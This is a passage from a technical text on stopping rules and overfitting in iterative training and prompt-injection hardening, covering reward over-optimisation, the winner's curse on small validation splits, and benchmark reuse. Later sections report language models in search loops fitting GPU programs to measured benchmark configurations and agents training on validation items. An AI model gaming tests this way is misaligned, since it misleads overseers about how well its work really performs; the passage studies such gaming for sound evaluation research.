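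### The over-optimisation curves

Random errors partly cancel out, but the model can learn to exploit a ranker that always errs in the same direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. They could then compare the score being optimised with the gold model's score.

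They measured how far a model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With d as the square root of this divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the true reward followed two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

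Best-of-n draws n outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. The true reward peaks where the derivative of its curve, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the true reward has risen by a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the true reward is back to its starting value.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b. It is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. The gain disappears at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. The decline is slower than for best-of-n:

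| Distance from the starting model, compared with the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times as far | 75% | 89% |
| Twice as far | 0% | 61% |

Both curves are fairly flat around the peak, so a team loses little by stopping somewhat early. It doesn't need to find the exact best round, which would take more measurements than most teams can make.

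A team can't use the curves to decide in advance when to stop, because a and b depend on the reward model and the team can estimate them reliably only after the true-reward curve has begun to bend. The curves also describe optimisation against one fixed reward model, so the old constants no longer apply if the team retrains its ranker between rounds. Rafailov and colleagues extended the work to DPO and similar methods in 2024. They found that quality deteriorated with these methods too, often before the first pass through the training data was complete, so the harm can begin within the first round.

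*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains the cause of over-optimization with an example of two possible answers. The first has a slightly higher estimated reward, but the estimate is much less certain. DPO ignores this uncertainty and favours the first answer, although the second is safer. The paper proposes training several models on separate parts of the data and combining them so that an answer is likely only if all of them give it a high probability.

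### When the ranker's score keeps rising

In *Dual-IPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train text-to-video models in rounds and update the reward model as they go. When they trained one model, Wan-1.3B, for one round more than in their main experiments, the reward model's score kept rising, but the result on VBench, a public benchmark for generated video, moved only from 88.32 to 88.33. Gao and colleagues' work would lead one to expect this pattern, though Yang, Yang and colleagues stopped before quality fell.

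They therefore stop once VBench and human evaluations no longer show meaningful improvement, regardless of the internal reward. The principle is sound, but they give no number for "meaningful", so an outsider couldn't check whether they had followed the rule.

A score can stall before the model reaches its limit. The VBench score of the smaller CogVideoX-2B rose from 80.91 to 81.69, 82.42 and 82.74 over three rounds. In the fourth, it fell to 82.33 with a fixed reward model but rose to 82.91 when Yang and colleagues updated the reward model. These differences are small and reported without error margins, but they are a reason to check the reward model before stopping. The Dual-IPO loop accepts an updated reward model only if it agrees with human rankings at least 75% of the time on a held-out set.

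A validation score can also keep rising after the model has stopped improving if it rewards the same things as the ranker. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another language model's activations, the numbers that model computes while reading the text. A second model answered questions from the reconstruction, and a judge scored the answers. They ran up to six rounds, stopped early when the validation gain became small, and chose the final model by its validation score.

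In one setup, with Qwen3-4B reconstructing what Llama 3.1 8B had read, this procedure selected round four:

| Model | Overall score | Repetitive outputs | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.389 | 1.5% | 29 words |
| After round 1 | 0.472 | 10.8% | 41 words |
| After round 4 | 0.624 | 36.6% | 48 words |

An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences repeat earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues had barred such outputs from serving as the preferred one in a pair, but repetition still grew, perhaps because outputs just under that threshold could still be preferred. The validation score didn't penalise repetition, so choosing a round by that score couldn't prevent it. A registered limit of 20% on repetitive outputs would have ruled out round four.

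The same judge model provided both the training rewards and the scores in the table, so a separate test is more informative. Zhao and colleagues ran one in which Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed texts from its own activations. The test used unfamiliar kinds of text, a different judge and some fixed checks. After four rounds, the score for recovering the intent of harmful requests had risen from 0.64 to 0.77. But on short patient summaries, the share of answers with the correct sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any text, and the share with the age correct to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. The rounds improved the recovery of general meaning but worsened the recovery of details that the reward rarely covered.

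The choice of reward can force a similar trade-off. When Chen and colleagues added a reward for beauty to POET, the share of images that beat DALL-E 3's on looks rose from 48% to 82%, but the share that beat them on matching the request fell from 56% to 42%, partly because the rewriter added decorative objects. The prompts also grew longer throughout training. Longer prompts went with higher win rates here, so length alone justifies a closer look but not stopping.

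### Cheap signals and costly ones

The DPO loss on held-out pairs is the stopping signal that takes the least compute, since it needs no new outputs. Barla and colleagues warn that early stopping on this loss is unreliable because the loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's outputs. For example, suppose the preferred output becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the model now produces the preferred output less often. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, which may be worse than either and which the loss on this pair doesn't measure.

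Comparing this loss across rounds is even less useful, because each reset of the reference model returns it to 0.69, whether the new model is better or worse than the previous one. A team can use the loss to catch a broken training run, but should not use it to choose a model.

The ranker's average score takes almost as little extra work, because the team has to rank the outputs anyway. It shows whether training is achieving what the ranker rewards. To find out whether the outputs are better, the team has to score new ones with something independent of the ranker, such as a different judge, a fixed check or people. In POET, one model ranks the training images and GPT-4o scores the final ones. Human reviewers preferred the new images to those from the original prompts 57.7% of the time on average, close to GPT-4o's 58.1%.

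An independent automated judge often uses less compute than people expect. In the activation study, validation and test scoring took about 6% of the computing time spent on DPO, while writing and ranking the training candidates took about 71%. Human judging takes much more effort. If people compare the new model's outputs with the incumbent's, they need about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, which is 26 hours of work at two minutes each. Detecting a win rate of 60% takes only about 200 comparisons.

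Even a good signal becomes less reliable the more it is used to guide training. In Dual-IPO, Yang and colleagues use VBench to decide when to update the reward model, discard an update or stop, and then report VBench as their main result. Each decision makes the final score less independent of the training. They recognise part of this risk and decline to adjust the reward to the benchmark's remaining weak spots, because that could improve the score without improving the videos.

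A team should use its best signal, the independent score, only at times it has set in advance, and decide beforehand what it will do based on the result. It can then check the easily collected signals as often as it likes to find faults.

### A procedure for ending the rounds

Suppose the team in the example now trains the email assistant itself and counts each trained model as one of its 48 candidates. For every search scenario, the assistant writes eight answers. A program checks which answers obey the injected instruction, and a judge ranks the rest by how well they complete the owner's task.

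During training, the team watches the loss only for signs of a crash. At the end of each round, it records the judge's average score, the length and repetitiveness of the outputs, and the KL divergence from the original assistant. Measuring KL divergence from the latest reference model would hide the drift of earlier rounds. If the model passes the benign gate, the team scores it once on the validation split. It doesn't score models saved partway through a round, because each would be another candidate. People read a fixed sample of outputs after every second round and before the team accepts the final model.

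The judge's score and the independent score together suggest what to do next:

| Judge's score on new outputs | Independent score | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model is improving | Run another round |
| Rises | Flat or falling | The model is exploiting the judge | Return to the incumbent and repair the judge |
| Falls | Falls | Wrong labels or unstable training | Read a sample of pairs, then retrain from the incumbent |
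| Flat, with few usable pairs | Flat | The prompts have little left to teach | Gather new prompts or stop |

Each round should start from the incumbent, even if a later model exists. A new model replaces the incumbent only if its gain is large enough to measure. On the 100 validation scenarios, the smallest convincing gain is five scenarios repaired and none newly broken. If each change were equally likely to be a repair or a break, all five would be repairs only 3% of the time.

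This requirement also limits how many rounds the split can support. With an ASR of 12%, the original assistant fails 12 scenarios, so at most two rounds can each repair five. A team that expects to need more rounds must add validation scenarios before the first one. Running each scenario several times would also reveal smaller changes, but only on the same tricks.

Some teams run all their rounds without such a check and choose among the saved models afterwards. The runs with swapped labels show that the last model is a poor default. Choosing the model with the highest score is better, but small differences between rounds are mostly noise. A sensible rule is to take the earliest round whose score is within one standard error of the best, since that model has usually moved less from its starting point. In Fu and Xue's main comparison, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points,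 so the rule would choose round three with clean labels and round two with 10% of pairs swapped. The chosen model still needs a fresh test, because the best of several scores tends to overstate how good the model is.

New prompts become necessary when the old ones stop producing pairs. To train against an attack, the team needs at least one answer that obeys the injected instruction and one that doesn't. If each answer obeys with probability p, the chance that eight answers include both kinds is

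1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

At p = 12%, about 128 of the 200 search scenarios yield a pair. At 2%, only about 30 do, and probably fewer in practice, because the remaining successes cluster in a few scenarios. Further rounds would train mostly on the judge's preferences about tone and completeness, where its errors matter most. The team can register a minimum, such as 60 usable scenarios, below which it must collect new attacks before continuing.

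Preference training also needs new prompts if the ASR keeps falling on the search scenarios but not on the validation scenarios, because the assistant is then learning those particular attacks. In the Dual-IPO study, training repeatedly on fixed pairs with a fixed reward model briefly improved the videos and then made them worse. Generating new prompts continuously, as that loop does, makes exact repeats rare. For the email assistant, the new scenarios should come from fresh attackers, and none may belong to the validation or test families.

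The team stops and keeps the incumbent if two rounds in a row produce no measurable gain, even after it has checked the judge and added prompts. Two rounds are weak evidence that no improvement is possible, but the cost of training can justify the limit. The team should record that it found no further measurable gain with this judge and these prompts.

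## How far the validation score overstates the result

Even one round of picking the defence with the best validation score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose the example team writes four equally good defences, each of which would let through 8% of attacks over an unlimited supply of scenarios. On the 100 validation scenarios, their ASRs might be 5%, 7%, 9% and 11%. These differences are due to chance, but the team picks the first defence and reports an ASR three percentage points too low.

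This effect is called the winner's curse. If the candidates differ in quality, the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from luck, and the size of each part can be estimated.

### The expected overstatement in one round

Hu and Tang treat a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent as the sum of three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error comes mainly from the incumbent. If the incumbent happened to do well on these cases, every candidate looks worse by the same amount, so this error doesn't affect which candidate wins. The own error differs from one candidate to the next, and picking the highest score favours candidates with a lucky one. On fresh cases, the expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain is

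(1 − h²) · σ · κ

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round. It equals √(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true gains and e that of the own errors.
- h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, s²/σ².
- κ is how many standard deviations the best of K normally distributed values lies above the mean, on average. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

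The winner's measured gain is therefore σκ above the round's mean, and on average only a fraction h² of that lead is real. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

Each candidate's own error e shrinks as the number of cases n grows, because e² = v/n, where v is the per-case variance of the noise specific to that candidate. We can calculate v as half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results on a case. If two equally good defences give different results on 10% of scenarios, v is 0.05. The table uses that value, four candidates and a true spread s of two points.

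| Validation cases | h² | Winner's measured lead over the round's average | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 | 6.1 points | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 3.1 points | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 2.5 points | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.76 | 2.4 points | 1.8 | 0.6 |

With 100 cases, for example, σ is √(0.02² + 0.05/100) = 0.03. The overstatement is then 0.56 × 0.03 × 1.03, or 1.7 points. A smaller split exaggerates the winner's lead and makes it harder to pick a good candidate.

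The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the invented team wrote all 48 of its candidates before scoring any, κ would be about 2.2 and the overstatement 3.7 points. Related scenarios can increase it more. If all ten scenarios in a family always succeeded or failed together, the 100 validation scenarios would be equivalent to only ten independent ones, and a single round of four candidates would overstate the gain by 7 points.

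The formula describes the best candidate before the team decides whether to accept it. Accepting only candidates that score above the incumbent raises the overstatement when most candidates are harmful. For example, suppose a candidate is truly three points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of three points. The candidate will look better than the incumbent 16% of the time, and in those cases its score will be too high by 4.6 points on average.

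### Why reuse breaks the formula

From the second round on, the incumbent is a past winner, and its score on the reused cases includes the luck that helped it win. The average shared error is then no longer zero, although the formula requires it to be.

Suppose the invented team's incumbent has a true ASR of 9% but scores 6% on the validation split. A new defence with a true ASR of 7% will score about 7% on average, so it looks one point worse although it is two points better. Every later candidate that wasn't lucky on the same scenarios also has to beat 6% rather than 9%. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can protect the loop from harmful changes, but it can also preserve an incumbent that won partly by luck.

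Their data fit this account, although the experiment didn't isolate lock-in as the cause. With 16 cases, the validation score overstated the gain from changes accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0 after allowing for acceptance. For changes accepted against an already selected incumbent, the overstatement was 5.2 points, while the same model predicted 9.7 for fresh cases. The first-round agreement holds only on average. In one setting the model predicted 5.9 points and the observed value was 1.9, and in another it predicted 7.0 and the observed value was 12.9.

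Luck inflates the incumbent's score further as more candidates are accepted, though each later acceptance adds less. With 16 cases, the inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds four to ten and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, after adjusting for how lucky the starting instruction had been on the same cases. With 256 cases, it had reached only 1.7 points by the last ten rounds.

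Drawing new cases for every round stops luck from accumulating in the validation score, but it may also remove the protection that reusing cases provides. In one exploratory comparison with 64 cases, the loop accepted twice as many changes with fresh cases, and its real gain was 14 points instead of 21. The comparison had three runs on each side in a single setting, so the result is only a hint.

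### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

In Hu and Tang's loops, which contain no attacks, a language model rewrites the instruction it follows to sort questions by type (TREC), sort messages from bank customers (Banking77) or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Most runs use a small model from the Qwen2.5 family. In each round, the model receives four failures and writes four new instructions.

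In what they call oracle runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 unused cases as well as the validation cases, to see which rewrites really helped. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often did, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When nearly all candidates are harmful, a loop that uses fresh cases each time can get steadily worse even though every change it accepts shows a gain on those cases.

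A second set of runs tested five hypotheses from a dated plan that was completed 13 minutes before the first run. Hu and Tang disclose that the analysis script followed ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. The main comparisons used four settings with eight runs of each version. Below, "greedy" means the plain keep-if-better rule.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
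| More validation cases increase the real gain | Going from 16 to 256 cases added 10.5 and 6.4 points on TREC, and 1.6 on GSM8K (p = 0.48) | Only on TREC |
| More validation cases reduce inflation | Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 cases and 1 to 5 with 256 | Yes in three settings; p = 0.058 in the fourth |
| With 16 cases, greedy loops make Banking77 worse | Real accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7 | No |
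| An acceptance threshold calibrated on a pilot run beats greedy | It ended 2.1 points lower on average with 16 cases | No |
| Choosing on half the cases and confirming on the other half beats greedy | It ended 1.6 points lower on average with 16 cases | No |

In the third result, real accuracy on Banking77 stayed about the same while the score on the 16 validation cases rose by 12.5 points. A team that saw only the validation score would have reported clear progress.

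It is surprising that the stricter acceptance rules failed, because the calibrated threshold had done better than greedy acceptance in isolated decisions on fresh cases. Hu and Tang suggest that an incumbent whose score was inflated by luck may already be hard to beat in a greedy loop, leaving fewer bad changes for a stricter rule to prevent. Strict rules also reject good changes. On TREC with 16 cases, a McNemar test at the 5% level accepted three changes in 16 runs and missed 7 to 12 points of real gain.

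The invented team's requirement that a change repair five scenarios and break no others is the same kind of test, so the team should expect it to reject some real improvements. The requirement still makes sense where accepting a bad change does a lot of harm, as in preference training, but the team shouldn't justify it by claiming that it leads to a better final result.

### Reported and real gains in prompt optimisers

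The overstatement extended beyond a weak model starting from a one-sentence instruction. Hu and Tang also started loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction, and they tested two published prompt optimisers. GEPA has a language model study failures and rewrite the prompt, and MIPROv2 searches a fixed list of proposed instructions. The table compares the gains on the validation cases and the 600 unused cases, in percentage points.

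| Method and starting point | Task | Reported, 16 cases | Real, 16 cases | Reported, 256 cases | Real, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
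| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures concern the scores the optimisers use to choose among prompts. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't contradict them. The figures are averages over five to eight runs. The loops had eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the results of the first four.

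The rows with a strong starting point are most relevant to a late hardening round, because little real improvement is left to find. In those rows, a 25-point gain was almost entirely luck.

A small validation split did not always make the search worse. GEPA's real gain was about the same with 16 cases as with 256, because scoring each prompt on fewer cases let it try far more prompts on the same budget. After 2,250 scored outputs, it had collected 91 programs with 16 cases and nine with 256. MIPROv2 compared the same proposed instructions with both split sizes, and on TREC the larger split doubled its real gain. A small split can therefore be reasonable for searching, as long as the result is measured on other cases.

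### Checking the gain on unused cases

Hu and Tang recommend checking the result on cases that the loop has never used. They scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 such cases. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 validation cases uses to score its candidates.

In the loops with 16 validation cases, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average. The check removed this bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single estimate from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Doubling the check to 128 cases reduced the error only to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred cases.

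Correcting the reported gain by formula is less reliable. When Hu and Tang shrank each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of h², the average bias nearly disappeared, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The logs show how much the candidates differ from one another, but not how much luck on the reused cases has raised the incumbent's score.

The check has to include the starting program, because its validation score may also be too high or too low by chance. In the MIPROv2 runs on TREC, the starting program's score on different sets of 16 cases ranged from 30 points below its real accuracy to 7 points above it. If the starting score was far too low, a program that improved only slightly would have shown a large gain, even though its final score was barely inflated.

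The invented team's 100 test scenarios provide such a check on its final result. If the original assistant and the final incumbent differ on ten of them, the difference in ASR has a standard error of about three percentage points. The team could confirm that a defence had lowered the ASR from 12% to 4%, but not that it had lowered it from 12% to 9%.

### The worst case in theory

Reuse can do more damage than choosing a lucky winner, because a search can learn from the scores and build its next candidate around them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this as a statistical problem of its own. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the two rates at which the error can grow with k candidates and n cases:

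candidates fixed in advance: √(log k / n)

candidates chosen after seeing earlier scores: √(k / n)

A simple attack explains the second rate. Suppose an attacker has 100 yes-or-no questions and 48 lists of random answers. Each list gets about 50 questions right, give or take five. The attacker flips every answer in each list that scored below 50, so the lists now beat chance by about four points on average. For each question, the attacker then takes the majority answer of the 48 lists. The advantages add up in proportion to the number of lists, k, while the randomness grows only with √k, so the combined list gets about 71% of these questions right, although it would still get 50% on new ones.

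*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes an attack in which the attacker prepares every query independently and uses the scores only to weight the final vote.

For the invented team's 48 candidates and 100 scenarios, the two expressions equal 20 and 69 points. They leave out constant factors and describe how the error can grow, so they are not forecasts. They do show that adaptive choice can require many more scenarios. Bringing the first expression down to five points would take about 1,550 scenarios, and the second about 19,200.

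A hardening loop can come close to this attack without anyone intending it. Suppose the team adds one filtering rule per round and keeps the rule if the validation ASR falls. After twelve rounds, the defence combines all the rules the team selected by score. Each rule may contribute a little real protection and a little luck. A loop that replaces the whole defence each time carries over less of that luck.

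### Public benchmarks survived years of reuse

If researchers came close to the worst case in practice, public benchmarks would have become useless long ago. Thousands of models have competed on the same image collections, and their designers could see earlier scores. To test this, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

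The drop probably occurred because the new images were somewhat different from the old ones, not because of overfitting. Mania and colleagues point out that newer models had had more time to adapt to the old test set, yet the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. A new test set for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also showed no overfitting.

Data competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner comparison, since the organisers hold back a second test set from the same source. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The 2014 paper had earlier said that such comparisons frequently revealed significant overfitting, citing individual competitions and forum discussions. A systematic survey should count for more than selected examples,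 although it doesn't show that the examples were wrong.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. From each batch of 30 training settings, they chose one by its validation score and one by its test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller language benchmark. The ranking of the model types hardly changed. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 batches, both methods chose the same settings.

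Fregonara and colleagues drew the 30 settings at random, so no setting depended on earlier scores. They warn that methods that learn from earlier results could produce larger gaps. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also found that harm from tuning is common, though about 60% of the runs it analysed showed none.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let language-model agents adapt to earlier scores for up to several hundred iterations per task. On eight datasets, the validation score stayed close to the score on unused data. The smallest validation sets had 5,000 items.

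### Whether a red team has the same protection

The several explanations researchers have offered for these results apply only partly to a red team with 100 scenarios and a search designed to improve the score.

One explanation is that competing models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If two models are lucky on the same images, choosing the higher-scoring one adds little luck to the winning score. Candidate defences that are variants of one prompt will also resemble each other, so this explanation applies to them to some extent.

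However, ImageNet's test set also has 50,000 images. With 85% agreement between models, the sampling error that each model doesn't share with the others is only about 0.12 points. With the same agreement on 100 scenarios, this error is 2.7 points, which is enough to determine which of many candidates scores highest. The Qwen loops compared rewrites of a single instruction, and their scores on 16 cases were still greatly inflated.

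Another explanation is the number of possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and Feldman and colleagues proved that in the worst case an attacker needs at least about m times as many queries to overfit a task with m categories by the same amount. Their best attack on ImageNet gained only about three points with 5,000 queries. A red-team scenario has two outcomes, success and failure, so a red-team score lacks this protection. Having many categories doesn't prevent the ordinary winner's curse. TREC has 50 categories and Banking77 has 77, and both showed large inflation on small splits.

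Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies are simple. A fresh agent given a 32-token description of a strategy, but not the validation data, usually matched the original result. Short descriptions limit overfitting because there are few of them. If a strategy is one of a million possible descriptions, a standard 95% bound puts the gap between its validation score and its true score at no more than 4 points with 5,000 cases, but 30 points with 100. A short defence prompt may well be simple in this sense, but with 100 scenarios the bound still allows a large gap.

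The overstatement also depends on what the search is trying to do. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that the damage depends on how people use a test set as well as on how often. Most benchmark users also want their models to work elsewhere. When Bertran and colleagues instead told their agents to maximise the validation score at all costs and gave them access to the individual validation items, 38 of 102 saved results were more than 10% better on the validation set than on unused data. Often, the agents had trained on the validation items.

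The invented team's search has no access to the validation scenarios, which rules out that shortcut. It still receives the scores, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models in a search loop can fit their programs to the test configurations even when nobody prompts them to cheat. Mechanisms such as the Ladder, which releases a new score only after a significant improvement, limit how much information a search can get from the scores.

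The worst case therefore overstates the error for most campaigns, while the benchmark results understate it for small ones. Hu and Tang's loops are closer in size to these small campaigns. After 20 rounds, inflation in their main greedy runs was 5 to 12 points with 64 cases and 1 to 5 with 256. With twelve rounds and 100 scenarios, the invented team should allow for an ASR a few points too low. The error would be smaller if the team's candidates disagree on fewer cases than the Qwen rewrites did, and larger if scenarios from the same family tend to succeed or fail together.

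### What a team loses

Overfitting to the validation split most obviously inflates the reported improvement. Suppose the invented team's attack success rate (ASR) falls from 12% to 5% on the validation split but only to 8% on unused scenarios. The team would report that the defence removed more than half of the successful attacks, when it removed only a third.

The ranking of close candidates also becomes unreliable. With the noise assumed in the formula's example, a defence that is truly two points worse than another will score better about 26% of the time on 100 scenarios and 40% of the time on 16. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations produce wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. Fregonara and colleagues' stable rankings don't remove this problem, since the one pair of models that changed places on MRPC differed by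 only 0.3 points.

Selection can also make the team stop too early. Suppose the team stops once the validation ASR falls to 5%. A defence with a true ASR of 8% has an 18% chance of scoring 5% or lower on 100 scenarios. If the team tries ten such defences and their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the target is 86%. Real candidates' results are positively correlated, so the chance will be lower, but the team could still easily stop without having truly met the target.

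A rule that stops the search when improvements run out can also fail, because lock-in makes real improvements harder to detect. In Hu and Tang's main oracle runs, the share of candidates that measured better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. On the 600 unused cases, the share fell only from 50% to 16%. Most of those late improvements were smaller than the measurement error, so some may not have been real. Even so, a series of rounds without a measured gain may partly reflect an incumbent that scored well by luck.

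Comparing two attackers is misleading if one had more rounds than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised similar comparisons with unequal numbers of tries. Suppose two equally capable attackers work on the same 100 scenarios, with the noise and true spread from the formula's example. One submits the best of four attacks and the other the best of 48. The second will score about 3.6 points higher on average, of which 2.0 points are luck and 1.6 are a real gain from choosing among more attacks. Scoring both attacks on unused scenarios removes the luck but not the benefit of the longer search. The new scores show which attack is stronger, but to find out which method is better, a team also has to give both attackers the same number of candidates.

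## When the search fits the test instead of the problem

A larger validation split weakens the winner's curse, because luck averages out over more cases. It doesn't help when the winning candidate relies on something all the cases have in common. Suppose every email in the invented team's collection has its injected instruction in the last paragraph, and one candidate defence deletes last paragraphs. It stops every attack in the 100 validation scenarios and would stop every attack in 10,000 more of the same kind, but it does nothing against an attacker who puts the instruction in the first paragraph.

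A validation score can be too high because of luck or because of fit, where a candidate depends on features of the test that real use doesn't share. Hu and Tang's check on 64 unused cases would expose a candidate that won by luck. The defence that deletes last paragraphs would still pass, because unused cases from the same collection share the feature it depends on. To detect fit, a team has to test on cases where that feature is different.

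### Programs that recognised their benchmark

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Víctor Gallego, August 2026) measured how much a search fits the test instead of the problem. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up GPU programs on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. For each task, the model started from a working program and had 10 to 15 rounds to improve it. In each round, it saw the current best program's code and detailed results, then proposed one new version.

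The loop measured each version on three configurations, which are settings such as the size of the problem. The score combined speed and correctness:

score = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3) · c₁ · c₂ · c₃

Here f is the speed as a share of what the hardware could achieve, and c is 1 if the answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A version that scored higher than the incumbent replaced it. Gallego scored the final incumbent on another configuration, which stayed hidden during the rounds. The task descriptions called for programs that work in any configuration, and no prompt included an instruction to game the score.

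In 53 of the 65 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain didn't carry over to the hidden configuration, where the program gave wrong answers or ran at most 2% faster than the original. If the 53 results were independent, the 95% interval for that share would be about 20% to 44%. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task, so the share could differ in other set-ups. But each speed was the median of repeated measurements, and noise can't explain the loss of an eightfold gain.

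A language model audited the 16 failures, and Gallego reviewed its findings:

| Cause of the failure | Cases | Example: speed on the measured configurations | Speed on the hidden configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting: the program is tuned to the measured settings and neglects others | 9 | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Wrong code on a branch that no measured configuration used | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |
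| A strategy that suits only the statistics of the measured data | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| No headroom: the hidden configuration was already near the hardware's limit | 2 | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

The fingerprinting example comes from a cryptographic task with a setting called the degree, which was 2 in every measured configuration. In round four, Opus 4.7 changed the program to use a highly optimised shortcut when the degree was 2 and the general code otherwise. In its explanation, it described degree 2 as "the benchmark case". The hidden configuration had degree 3, so the program used the neglected general code and ran 10% slower than the original. More measurements at degree 2 would have confirmed the eightfold gain without revealing this slowdown.

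A rule against one way of fitting the test can leave another that works just as well. The task description had forbidden the models to hardcode configuration values. The program followed that rule because it read the degree at runtime and only then chose the shortcut.

Gallego recommends searching the code for such branches, since this takes little effort. But that search would miss one of the nine fingerprinted programs, which had no new branch. Opus had rewritten a multiplication routine in a way that worked well when the program used it three times at once. The hidden configuration used it fifteen times at once, which exhausted the chip's fastest memory, and the program ran at a third of its original speed. The model's reasoning over ten rounds contained no mention of that configuration, so the problem could only be found by running the program on it.

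The two cases without headroom weren't faults, so the failure rate by itself overstates how much the search fit the test. The boundaries between the causes are also uncertain. A second language model, without access to the first one's grades, agreed with it on the cause for 15 of 21 audited programs, and on whether the program had gamed the test for 18 of 21.

### When the hidden configuration wasn't hidden

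The failure rate also misses some programs that fit the test instead of the problem. Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions revealed the hidden configuration by mistake. Four winning programs contained a branch written for that configuration, and all four passed the hidden test. Because those branches relied on information from the description, passing was poor evidence that the programs would work elsewhere.

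Gallego then ran the three tasks again with each model, once with the original description and once with the revealing details removed. Removing the details eliminated all the branches that depended on them. The pass rate hardly changed, going from seven of nine programs to eight, because most of the general programs also did well on the hidden configuration. In one case, the leak had masked a failure. GPT-5.5's program for the Kyber task ran 2.31 times as fast as the original when the description revealed the hidden configuration, and 0.68 times as fast when it didn't.

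Removing the details didn't always hide the configuration. In another task, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden width, 32 bytes, which is a common published standard. That program tuned every width it listed and ran about 21 times as fast as the original on the hidden one. Listing the possible settings is therefore a legitimate solution if the list covers every setting that occurs in real use and the program handles all the entries well, not just the measured ones.

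### Selection alone can find a bad fit

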